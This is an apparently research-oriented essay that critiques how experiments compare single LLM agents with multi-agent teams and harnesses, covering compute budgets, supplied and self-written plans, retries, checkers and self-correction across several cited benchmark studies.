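PlanCraft tasks are short sequences in which each action depends on the one before. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The recipe lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two assignments added little except messages.

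These explanations fit the scores, but Kim and colleagues drew them from reading traces and did not test them separately. A useful test would be to instruct the single finance agent to research the same three topics in turn. If its score rose to about 60%, the list of topics would explain the gain better than the extra agents do.

The independent teams did worst on five of the six benchmarks, but their scores are a poor measure of what separate attempts can achieve. Their aggregator may not compare the answers or take a vote, so a right answer can end up beside two wrong ones with nothing to show which is correct.

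Most of these comparisons are between one agent and three, so they provide little evidence about the best team size. In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents. Gemini-2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. With the stronger Gemini-2.5 Pro, the decentralised team peaked at fewer than seven agents, and the centralised team gained little beyond five.

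### What 20 tasks can establish

On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so one task is worth 5 percentage points. The 95% interval around a typical score extends about 20 points either way. GPT-5 scored 65% alone on SWE-bench Verified and 70% in a decentralised team, a difference of one task. Averaging over models reduces random variation between runs, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks because every model attempted the same 20.

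The small samples also make it hard to tell whether a team of small models can beat a larger model working alone. On Terminal-Bench, an independent team of GPT-5-mini agents solved 9 tasks and a single GPT-5 agent solved 6. On SWE-bench, the best GPT-5-nano team solved 7 and a single GPT-5-mini agent solved 8. Both systems in each pair had the same tools.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule that adding agents tends to help when a single agent scores below about 45% and to hurt when it scores above that. On these two benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. The statistical support is weaker than that record suggests, because the term for the rule in their regression loses significance (p = 0.105) once they allow for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The single-agent score itself remains significant,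 but this only means that systems in general score higher where single agents do.

Chance can also produce the pattern. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that an unlucky run lowers the single agent's score and raises the team's apparent gain by the same amount. If we plot the gain against the single-agent score, the fitted slope tends towards

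λβ − (1 − λ)

Here β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variance in single-agent scores that reflects real differences. Even if β is zero, the fitted slope is negative. For the nine models on SWE-bench, λ is about 0.87, so chance alone would give a slope of about −0.13. The slope for the best team's gain is −0.50, so chance explains only part of the pattern on that benchmark, and weaker models may well have gained more from teams.

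### Budget, the confound that remains

Teams and single agents with the same tools can still use different amounts of compute. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of iterations and the total reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. But their listed settings allow 10 iterations for a single agent, 27 for a debating team and 45 for the workers in a centralised team. Single agents and centralised teams had nearly the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that centralised teams used about three times as many tokens.

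The teams' extra iterations matter most for the finance result. Each question would take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, and a single agent could run out of iterations before it had searched enough, so some of the teams' 28-point gain may come from extra searches. Extra iterations can't explain why the teams did worse on PlanCraft, where they were also allowed more of them.

"The same budget" can also mean several things, and the choice can change which system wins. In this invented example, a step is one model call and any tool call it makes. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to an agent's history, and every call rereads the whole history. A team has three workers that each take eight steps in parallel, and a coordinator that makes one call to divide the work and another to combine the reports. The team takes 26 steps, reads about 226,000 tokens, finishes in the time of 10 consecutive steps and solves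 55% of the tasks.

A single agent that takes n steps reads 1,000 × n × (n + 1) tokens. The provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text the model has already processed. From these, we can work out how many steps the single agent gets under each kind of match.

| What is equal | Single agent's steps | Single agent's success (%) | Winner (team scores 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit for each agent | 8 | 40 | Team |
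| Time | 10 | 45 | Team |
| Total tokens read | 14 | 52 | Team |
| Money | 19 | 58 | Single agent |
| Total steps | 26 | 64 | Single agent |

Every row compares the same systems. Matching time favours the team because its workers run in parallel. Matching tokens limits the single agent because it keeps rereading one long history. Matching cost gives it more steps because repeated text is billed at a discount. Someone waiting for an answer should compare systems at equal time, and a company paying for thousands of tasks should compare them at equal cost. If the choice isn't clear, an experimenter can run both systems at several limits and report all the results.

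Published comparisons use different units. Fu and colleagues limit each run of Core to 15 steps for the main agent and 10 for the search helper, but a team can run Core several times, so the limit doesn't apply to the team as a whole. Yang and Shi count only the tokens the models write, including hidden reasoning. In their pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so if they counted both, a team's total would consist mostly of copies of the same prompt.

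Giving a team the same total budget as a single agent can leave each member with too little to work with. Suppose a repair takes six tool calls in a row: find the file, open it, edit it, run the tests, edit again and rerun the tests. With a limit of 12 calls, a single agent can finish. Four agents that split the calls equally get three each, so none can finish the repair alone. The same applies to tokens. If every system that Kim and colleagues tested really had 4,800 reasoning tokens, a single agent had about 670 per turn, a centralised team 170 and a hybrid team 110. A team that loses under such a limit might win with a larger one.

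### Equal thinking tokens without tools

Budgets are easier to match when agents have no tools. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. They tested whether teams seem better mainly because they use more computation, a view they attribute to Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system.

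The questions required a model to combine several facts. The single agent used the whole budget in one call. In the main team design, a planner broke the question into steps and the workers divided the budget equally. Four other designs used parallel subtasks, specialised roles, debate or a choice among independent answers.

With 100 thinking tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent averaged 29.0% across four models and two benchmarks. With 500, the single agent averaged 39.0% and debate 38.0%. At every budget above 100, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best, even though the design slightly favours teams by not counting messages between agents as thinking tokens.

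Models don't always use the thinking budget they are given, though. With a budget of 100 thinking tokens on one benchmark, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 36.8% alone and 65.4% in the main team design. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini call produces far less visible reasoning than the budget allows, while a team's several calls produce more in total under the same budget. Some of the team's apparent advantage may therefore come from extra reasoning, which is a good reason to record actual token use as well as the limit.

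Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument for single agents. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team passes on. If the messages are produced from C alone, they can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another. An ideal reader of C could write the messages itself and then answer as the team would, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's.

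Unlike an ideal reader, a real model can overlook facts in a long context, so a team that filters the text may do better, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. Tools create another exception, because if three agents search the web separately, their messages can include pages that the single agent never opened, and M no longer depends only on C. The argument applies well to a fixed question with all the evidence supplied, but much less well to the finance tasks, where the agents have to find the evidence.

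### A shared token limit with tools

Yang and Shi combined tools with a strict token limit. Their agents handle airline, retail and telecom customer service, with another model playing the customer. The team consists of an orchestrator that talks to the customer, a database agent, which is the only one that can call tools, and a policy adviser. All three share one pool of tokens, set at four times the 75th percentile of what a single agent wrote per conversation. The single agent ran without a limit.

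The team scored lower in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed the basic checks and tied in the other. The average loss was 30.5 points. About a third of the team's conversations ended because it ran out of tokens, and these conversations account for 74% of the loss. Gemini 3 Flash's score on telecom tasks fell from 91.3% to 10.7%, and 68% of its team's conversations ended this way.

Removing the limit helped in one of the three comparisons where Yang and Shi tried it. The team's 22-point loss became a tie, but the team used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did. In the other two, a 13-point loss shrank only to 10 points and a tie remained a tie. The 45% rule also did poorly here. It predicted that teams would win the two comparisons where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but the team lost both.

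A shortage of tool calls doesn't seem to explain the losses. The database agent could make only four lookup calls in a row, but raising the limit to 25 in two comparisons barely changed the results. Instead, the orchestrator's planning used up much of the budget.

To separate the effect of planning from that of dividing the work, Yang and Shi also tested a single agent that followed a similar cycle of planning and review, with the same token limit as the team.

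| Tasks and model | Single agent (%) | Single agent with planning and review (%) | Team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| Telecom, GPT-5-nano | 32.7 | 27.3 | 19.3 |
| Airline, GPT-5-nano | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

On the telecom tasks, the team did worse than a single agent with the same limit and a similar procedure, by 24 points with one model and 8 with the other. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of dividing the work, except that the single agent saw the tool descriptions while planning and the team's orchestrator did not. The orchestrator often asked for tools that didn't exist or used the wrong argument names, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the orchestrator's orders to change a record exactly as written. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised that share to 72% in a small trial. Yang and Shi did not repeat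 the full experiment with this fix, so the gaps of 24 and 8 points combine the effect of dividing the work with the effect of planning without the tool descriptions.

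## Experiments that add or remove planning

A cycle of planning and review made no clear difference to Yang and Shi's single agent. That result would be hard to interpret even if both versions had had the same token limit, because a planning component can add information about the task, extra text for the model to read or write, and a rule about the order of actions.

In the login example, a plan that names the file with the flaw gives the agent information it would otherwise have to find. A harness that blocks edits until the agent has run the tests adds an ordering rule. Generic advice to think ahead mostly adds text, which takes up context and may make the model more careful whatever its content. Removing a planner removes everything it adds at once, so an experimenter who wants to know why it helped also needs conditions that remove only some of it.

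| Condition | Extra text | Task information | Stated order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | No | No | No |
| Shuffled words, as long as the plan | Yes | No | No |
| The plan's steps in random order | Yes | Yes | No |
| The full plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The shuffled words are a sham control, like a placebo in a drug trial. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) had already tried placebo guidance with ReAct in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They varied the guidance and the worked examples in the prompt to see how much performance depended on the content of the guidance and on how closely the examples resembled the question.

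### A supplied plan against shuffled words

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, by Yukun Zhang, Kemu Xu and Yishen Chen, uses three of these four conditions on retail tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. In these tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change orders. A hidden oracle then checks the result.

All four conditions use the same tools. In the Minimal condition, the agent has its instructions and tools but no plan. In the Fixed condition, it also receives a plan that a person wrote in advance for that task. In the Sham condition, it instead receives shuffled words from the shop's policy, repeated or cut to match the plan's word count. The Fixed and Sham texts appear in the same wrapper, which labels them as a task plan. In the Self condition, the model writes its own plan before it starts.

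For one task, the exchange of a water bottle and a desk lamp, the plan and the sham text are each 95 words long. The plan lists the tool for finding the customer, then the tools for loading the account, the order and the alternative products, and ends with the exchange. The sham text includes phrases like "user to to changed The zip".

The table gives the percentage of runs that the oracle accepted, for 23 tasks that required a change to the shop's records.

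| Model | Minimal | Sham | Self | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.3 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 70.6 |
| Doubao Pro | 52.2 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 63.8 |
| Kimi 32k | 11.6 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen Turbo | 10.2 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| All four | 34.3 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 43.6 |

Zhang, Xu and Chen matched Fixed and Sham runs by model, task and repeat number, which gave 265 pairs. Fixed succeeded in 19 more runs than Sham, a difference of 7.17 percentage points. Resampling tasks gave a 90% interval of 1.15 to 13.36 points. The more usual 95% interval would just include zero if the errors are roughly normal.

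Sham scored 1.89 points above Minimal, with a 90% interval from −3.45 to +7.09. There is no sign that the nonsense text harmed the agents, which would have made the real plan look better than it was. But the interval is too wide to show that extra text has no effect. Without the sham control, the experimenters would have credited the plan's content with the whole difference of about 9 points between Fixed and Minimal.

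Some runs ended at the customer's first reply, before the software had inserted any text. Zhang, Xu and Chen kept these runs in the main analysis. Dropping the 25 affected pairs raises the estimate only to 7.50 points. Dropping them is safer than dropping runs in which an agent ignored a tool, because the runs that ended at the first reply did so before the plan could influence them.

The benefit was concentrated in complex tasks. Fixed beat Sham by 13.0 points on tasks with longer reference solutions and by 2.1 points on the others, so the complex tasks accounted for 16 of the 19 extra successes. Zhang, Xu and Chen measured complexity by number of actions, depth of dependencies and number of different tools, but all three measures split the 23 tasks the same way, so they amount to one exploratory result.

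The estimate also depends on which models are in the sample. Dropping any one model gives an estimate between 5.05 and 10.20 points, but the 90% interval includes zero when the dropped model is DeepSeek or Qwen. Zhang, Xu and Chen excluded a fifth model, MiniMax, from the average because it solved nothing in the Minimal condition. It solved nothing with the plan either, and adding its 27 pairs would lower the estimate to about 6.5 points.

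The study's other results lean in the same direction, though less clearly. In a second retail experiment with 16 tasks, Fixed beat Sham for five of six models, by 6.7 to 20.0 points. In a pilot with six airline tasks, Fixed scored 25 points higher than Sham with DeepSeek and 8 points higher with Doubao, the same with two models, and 10 points lower with Claude Haiku. Each airline figure is based on 10 or 12 pairs.

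### What the plan writers knew

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody recorded what the plan writers knew about the solutions. The plan for the lamp exchange includes an order of preference for the lamp's power source: AC adapter, then battery, then USB. Without the plan, an agent would presumably learn this order only from the customer. The plan also covers the case in which the customer revises the request, with an instruction to exchange only the items the customer finally confirms. The writer therefore seems to have known how this conversation would go.

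The software checked the plans for forbidden field names and for some long passages from the hidden task data. That guards against direct copying, but a writer who had read the solution could still paraphrase it.

If the writers did know the solutions, the 7.17 points measure the value of a partial answer key more than the value of planning. Such a plan works much like a tool that looks up the customer's preferences, so under the rule of classifying a component by what it lets the model learn, it is closer to tool access than to orchestration. Leaked information could also explain why complex tasks benefited most, since a plan for a longer solution reveals more information. A better experiment would limit the plan writers to the shop's policy and the customer's opening message, and would record that restriction.

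The sham control can't settle this, because shuffling removes the plan's information, order and readability together. Presenting the real steps in random order would show how much the order matters. A readable plan for a different task would show whether agents benefit from having any coherent plan, although it could also mislead them.

### Plans that the models wrote themselves

Tran and Kiela's argument about messages between agents implies that a plan the model writes from its own prompt can't add information about the answer, though it may help the model organise what it already has. The Self condition is therefore the better test of planning as orchestration. It is also closer to what most harnesses do, since they don't have a person write a plan for every customer.

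Only Qwen clearly benefited from writing its own plan, scoring 15.5 points higher than with no plan (90% interval 6.9 to 24.1). Doubao gained 7.3 points, but the interval includes zero, and DeepSeek and Kimi gained nothing. Compared with the supplied plan, the self-written plan was 3.4 points better for Qwen and 4.3 to 10.4 points worse for the other three. Each of these four differences is uncertain, but they fit the suspicion that the supplied plans contained something the models couldn't work out in advance.

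Even Qwen's gain may not come from planning itself. Agents that wrote their own plans used 6% to 37% more tokens than Minimal agents. The planning calls accounted for less than 3% of their tokens, so most of the increase probably came from longer runs and from rereading the plan. The sham text doesn't control for this, because it matches the length of the supplied plan and involves no extra model call. A closer control would give the model the same extra call but have it write something other than a plan, such as a summary of the shop's policy.

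Tests of supplied plans and tests of self-written plans also inform different decisions. A company that handles thousands of similar refunds could reasonably pay an expert to write one good procedure, and would want to know how well its model follows it. A company with varied requests needs to know whether the model's own plans improve results enough to justify the tokens they use. The 7.17-point result is relevant to the first company, provided its expert can write useful guidance without knowing each customer's request.

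### Ordering rules that also restrict tools

A harness can enforce the order of steps rather than just suggest it, and this often changes what the agent can do. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested this with two small models on a loan-loss calculation and a contract-classification task. The harness divides each task into four states, such as loading the data, validating it, calculating and reporting. In each state, the agent must call the one tool available to it. The baseline agent chooses its own calls.

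In the notation of the first section, the set of tools T contains only one tool at each step, and the decision function π chooses only the settings θ. Both agents can have the same tools over the whole task, but the actions available to them at each step differ. An agent following the fixed sequence can't go back and reload the data if it notices a faulty record while calculating. The person who designed the sequence has done the planning, and the rule that imposes the plan also restricts tool access. Dhage's harness also checks each tool's output and retries failures, so its effect on the score combines all of these changes.

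That effect had little room to appear, because the agents succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs with or without the harness. Dhage mainly tested whether repeated runs were identical, measuring the share whose complete record matched the most common one. On the contract task, that share fell from 79% to 68% with Qwen and from 56% to 38% with Gemma. On the loan task, it rose from 42% to 55% with Gemma.

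Dhage traced these changes to the wording of a plan that the models wrote before starting. If one run had "load_document" and another had "Load Document", they counted as a mismatch even if the actions were the same. When Dhage required the plan to list the correct tool for each state, the share of identical runs rose to between 98% and 100%. But the increase is largely a result of how the runs were measured, because only one plan could pass this check and the software recorded its own standard version instead of the model's words. The agents' actions had already been nearly identical, so the increase is weak evidence that planning made them behave more consistently.

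A third condition could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the restriction. It would state the recommended order in the prompt but leave every tool available at every step. Comparing it with the baseline would show what agents gain from knowing the order, and comparing it with the forced version would show what the restriction adds.

*The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), a test by the company Workloft, also varied planning and tool access together. The first harness required the agent to explore, plan, implement and verify, gave it four tools and stopped any command after 20 seconds. The second required no workflow, gave the agent only a shell and let it choose its own time limit. The first failed 3 of 32 runs and the second failed none. All three failures came from a task with a 35-second build, so the time limit is a much better explanation than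 the mandatory plan. On the remaining tasks, which every agent passed, the second harness was 13% to 17% cheaper, but the test can't show whether the saving came from dropping the workflow or from changing the tools.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) kept the tools fixed and varied whether the harness or the model controlled the procedure. The agents used the same three tools to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. In one version, the harness fetched each page of records, retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. In the other, the model had to decide on these steps itself. Seven models attempted one task five times in each version. With the harness in control, all seven had perfect scores and submitted identical files. With the model in control, four still had perfect scores, GPT-4o averaged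 0.4 out of 1, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

A fixed procedure made a large difference to the weaker models and none to the stronger ones. Not all of that difference comes from planning, because the second version also requires the model to retype every record in its submission, and Llama often fetched most of the data and then submitted nothing.

### One flag in τ-bench

The same team also tested τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Its software includes four agent strategies, which a user selects with a single flag. Tool-calling uses the model's built-in format for calls, and few-shot adds example conversations. With act, the model writes each action as text. ReAct is much the same, except that the model first writes a thought before each action. The table gives the average reward on 15 retail tasks, with one attempt at each.

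| Strategy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

Changing only the flag changed GPT-4o's score by 0.267, or four tasks. It also changed the ranking, since GPT-4o tied with Sonnet under act and came last under ReAct. The few-shot row needs extra caution because some of τ-bench's demonstrations overlap its test tasks.

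The closest comparison to a planning ablation is between act and ReAct. Adding written thoughts lowered the score by two tasks for each Claude model and by four for GPT-4o, but this is thin evidence that written thoughts hurt performance. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues repeated the tool-calling run with Sonnet and changed nothing, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. Chance alone can therefore move a score by 0.133, half of the largest gap in the table. GPT-4o did better with tool-calling than with ReAct on six tasks and worse on two, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.289).

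ReAct came last with all three models. If the four strategies were equally good, the same strategy would come last with all three about once in 16 experiments, ignoring ties. This makes it somewhat more likely that ReAct is really worse, at least for these models and this version of ReAct.

The flag also changes how the software handles tool calls. If a model makes several calls at once, the tool-calling strategy runs only the first. It also ends the task when a call is badly formed, whereas ReAct tolerates the error. The four strategies share one list of tools, but a model that often makes formatting mistakes in practice has less access to them under tool-calling. This difference favours ReAct, so it can't explain ReAct's low scores. But it means the 0.267 isn't purely an effect of planning, even though the experimenters changed only one setting.

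### A harness that came with specifications

The documents that accompany a harness can also give agents extra information. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026), agents built the same web service ten times with a harness and ten times without. The service passes customers' requests to an ordering system and must respond correctly when that system is slow or fails. A separate evaluator ran 178 acceptance tests that the agents never saw.

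*Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a summary of the test by an AI agent called Foma, reports that GPT-6 Sol passed every test in all ten runs both with and without the harness, but the harness raised its cost from about $0.41 to $2.68 per run. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna passed in 3 of 10 runs without the harness and in 10 of 10 with it, at $0.27 per successful run. Luna's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.003), but all the runs concern a single service.

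The harness included instructions for checking the service's behaviour. Only the agents that used it also received formal specifications of the interfaces, with worked examples of what should happen after failures. Luna's improvement could therefore come from the control loop, the specifications, or both. Jain's design can't separate these effects, a limitation acknowledged in Foma's summary.

Without the harness, Luna's rejected runs still passed at least 144 of the 178 tests, so it could build most of the service. In some, it returned the wrong status code after an order timed out. A specification with a worked example of that case states the right code, so the document alone could plausibly have prevented this error. Luna also sent messages with an unexpected header, which a precise description of the message format could have helped prevent. In another case, the program looked for a password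 under the name `ORDER_API_API_KEY` when the launch settings supplied `ORDER_API_KEY`. An interface specification wouldn't normally cover the launch settings, so running the service and checking it is the more likely remedy.

The brief that all the agents received was already unusually detailed, so the specifications may have added few new requirements and mainly restated existing ones in a form that was easier to follow and test against. Two more groups of ten Luna runs would help separate the explanations, one with the specifications but no checking instructions and one with the instructions but no specifications. If the specifications alone brought Luna close to ten out of ten, a team could give them to its agents and avoid most of the cost of running the loop.

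## Experiments that add retries and verification

Jain's harness included an instruction for agents to check their work, and Dhage's harness repeated steps whose output failed a check. Both rules give an agent another chance to get the task right. An experimenter who adds such a rule needs to separate the benefit of the extra chance from the benefit of any new information the rule gives the agent.

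### Three kinds of retry

People use "retry" for three different things. In the login example, the harness could resend a test command that timed out, discard the edits and restart the task, or show the model its failed repair with the failing test and ask for a correction.

| Kind of retry | What the model sees | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed tool call | The result of the repeated call | The same failures at the same points, with the rule on and off |
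| Making a fresh attempt | The original task only | The same set of attempts with a random choice and with a selector |
| Revising after feedback | The task, its earlier attempt and a comment | Fresh attempts at equal cost, and revision after a comment with no content |

Retrying failed calls matters most on long tasks with unreliable tools. Suppose a task takes 20 calls, each call fails at random 10% of the time, and a single failure ruins the task. The agent succeeds 12% of the time. If the harness retries each failed call once, that rises to 82%. Retrying doesn't help when the call itself contains a mistake, and it can do harm when the call worked but the reply was lost. For example, a customer may receive the same refund twice.

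A rule for retrying failed tool calls is partly a form of tool access, because an agent that has it gets answers from its tools more often. The baseline agent should still see the error message, since many models will repeat the call without being told to. The rule's effect is the difference in results between the agent that has it and this baseline.

Dhage's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retries, because they were only one part of the harness. The software also reissued requests that failed because of temporary faults at the model provider, and never scored those failures. That is sensible in a study of consistency, but in a test of retry rules it would remove some of the failures the rules are meant to handle.

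### What repeated attempts can gain

If an agent succeeds on 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that three attempts include at least one success is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

The harness has to submit one result, so this 65.7% is not the agent's success rate. If the harness picks one of the three at random, or always submits the last, it succeeds 30% of the time, as before. To do better, it needs a selector that can distinguish good results from bad ones.

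Suppose a checker accepts a share a of correct results and a share b of wrong ones. The harness makes up to three attempts, submits the first one the checker accepts, and submits the third if the checker rejects them all. With success rate p per attempt, the overall success rate is

pa(1 + q + q²) + q²p(1 − a), where q = 1 − pa − (1 − p)b

Here q is the chance that the checker rejects an attempt. A perfect checker (a = 1, b = 0) gives 65.7%. A checker that accepts right and wrong results at the same rate gives 30%, however strict it is.

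Even 65.7% is usually too optimistic for a benchmark, because tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent succeeds on 60% of attempts at half the tasks and never at the other half, its average success rate is still 30%, but three attempts include at least one success only 47% of the time. Each attempt also needs to start from the same state. An agent that cancelled the wrong order on its first attempt faces a different task on its second unless the experimenter restores the database.

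For some tasks, a harness can choose among several answers by majority vote, without a checker. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, and a majority vote among nine answers was right 88.2% of the time. A debate among copies of the model, which also produced nine responses, reached 83.0%. But voting works only when equivalent answers look alike, and two correct repairs of the login code may have no lines in common.

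### How a checker brings tools back in

Most agent tasks therefore need a checker, and a checker can give one condition information that the other lacks. If the harness runs a test suite that the agent can't run, it has added an execution tool, even though the agent's tool list hasn't changed. The table ranks checkers by the information they can use.

| What the checker can use | Example | What adding it measures |
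|---|---|---|
| The transcript | The model rereads its own work | Orchestration, if both conditions have the same budget |
| Tools the agent already has | The harness runs the visible tests before finishing | Orchestration, because the agent could have run them itself |
| A tool the agent lacks | Only the checker can search the web | Tool access and checking together |
| The full state of the environment | A script reads every cell of a spreadsheet | Privileged information and checking together |
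| The hidden grader | The harness stops when the answer is correct | An upper limit on what checking could add |

The checker should also use the same model as the agent, because a stronger model would add capability even if it only read the transcript and added no tools.

More information usually makes a checker more accurate. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two checkers with human verdicts on 120 runs in desktop software. A script that read the application's state matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and a language model judging the recorded run matched it on 95. Some errors are almost invisible on screen, such as typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges that could use tools and inspect the environment scored 0.13 higher than text-only judges on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms.

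Checking the database state isn't always enough to verify a task. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a run that completed its task even though the database looked the same before and after, so a script that expected a change would have rejected it. In another run, an agent created a duplicate event and added a session to the wrong copy. Every call succeeded, so a judge that read only the transcript could easily have accepted the result, but the database showed that the real event hadn't changed.

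### Self-correction with and without outside information

Research on self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer, had this problem before agents became common. Some early papers reported large gains from a loop that used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the correct answers, allowing up to two rounds of revision.

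| Model and test | First answer (%) | Two rounds, correct answers known (%) | Two rounds, correct answers unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Every gain turned into a loss. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options, so learning that an answer is wrong helps a lot. If GPT-3.5 had ruled out each rejected option and guessed among the rest, it would have reached about 88% after two rounds, close to the 89.7% that the loop achieved. That gain is therefore almost no evidence that the model could find its own mistakes.

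A weak first prompt can also make revision look more effective than it is. On a constrained writing task, Huang and colleagues reproduced an improvement from 53.0% to 61.1% after revision, but the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the original prompt had. When they put that description into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

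Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that any experiment claiming to show self-correction should start from the best first answer the model can give with the information available to the corrector. They call it unfair to use a search engine only for correction, since the model could have searched before answering. In their survey, they found no reliable evidence that prompted models could correct themselves on general tasks without outside information. Correction worked when reliable outside feedback was available, and on some unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately.

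Kamoi and colleagues argue that correction with a code interpreter is fair because a model can't easily use an interpreter to improve its first answer. This was reasonable for models that answered in one reply, but a coding agent can run its program many times before submitting an answer. By their own rule, a comparison today should provide the interpreter both with and without the correction step.

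*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested correction with and without tools. Its system writes an answer, checks it with a search engine or a Python interpreter, and revises it. In the version without tools, the model had to produce its own evidence or review its program without seeing the output. The results below show ChatGPT's exact matches in percent.

| Test | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool |
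|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (search) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA (search) | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K (interpreter) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP (interpreter) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP (interpreter) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

Revision added an average of 6.7 points on the three question-answering tests with search and 1.5 without it. On the three mathematics tests, it added an average of 7.0 points with the interpreter's output and 5.5 without it. Gou and colleagues stress the importance of outside feedback, which fits the question-answering results much better than the mathematics results. The 12-point gain on TabMWP without the interpreter might come from a correction prompt that explained the task better than the first prompt, as in the writing experiment.

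The first answers to the factual questions used no search, so the 6.7 points could reflect checking, web access or both. Gou and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, in which a ReAct agent searched before answering and CRITIC then revised its answer. Revision raised the score by 8.4 points on AmbigNQ and 11.8 on TriviaQA, and lowered it by 1.2 on HotpotQA. This is better evidence that checking can help an agent that already has search. But on TriviaQA, the ReAct agent's answers initially scored 9 points below those produced without search, so some of the gain only made up for that deficit.

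These models are old, and the pattern may not carry over to current ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2026 result by Li that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose remaining errors are harder to fix. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes models trained to reason at length. Such a model may revise its answer several times before it replies, so this kind of test measures only what one more explicit revision adds.

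### Revising an attempt or starting again

When feedback does help, the next step is to compare it with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison on short programming problems. GPT-4 wrote several programs for each problem, then explained each test failure and wrote repairs. With ten initial programs and one repair for each, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as with 20 independent programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs for each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 independent programs. Starting from more initial programs helped more than repairing the same ones repeatedly.

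The share of repairs that passed also rose from 33.3% to 52.6% when human programmers, rather than GPT-4, explained the failures. Both the repair condition and the fresh attempts could use the full set of tests that defined success, so both could identify any correct program they produced. The ratios between their success rates are therefore fair, but an agent that couldn't see those tests would have lower absolute rates.

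*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared four ways of retrying short Python problems, using three small models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models either started afresh or were given their failed program along with a bare notice of failure (the placebo), the real test output, or the real test output and an instruction to write a reflection on the mistake. Fresh attempts did best with the two smaller models and tied for best with the 7-billion-parameter model. The real test output gave no measurable improvement over the bare notice.

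The problem seems to have been showing models the failed program. Models shown their last attempt wrote a nearly identical program in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. Showing the smallest model its last attempt lowered its score by 6.1 points (p = 0.006). Without the placebo, a gain from having another attempt could have looked like an effect of the test output.

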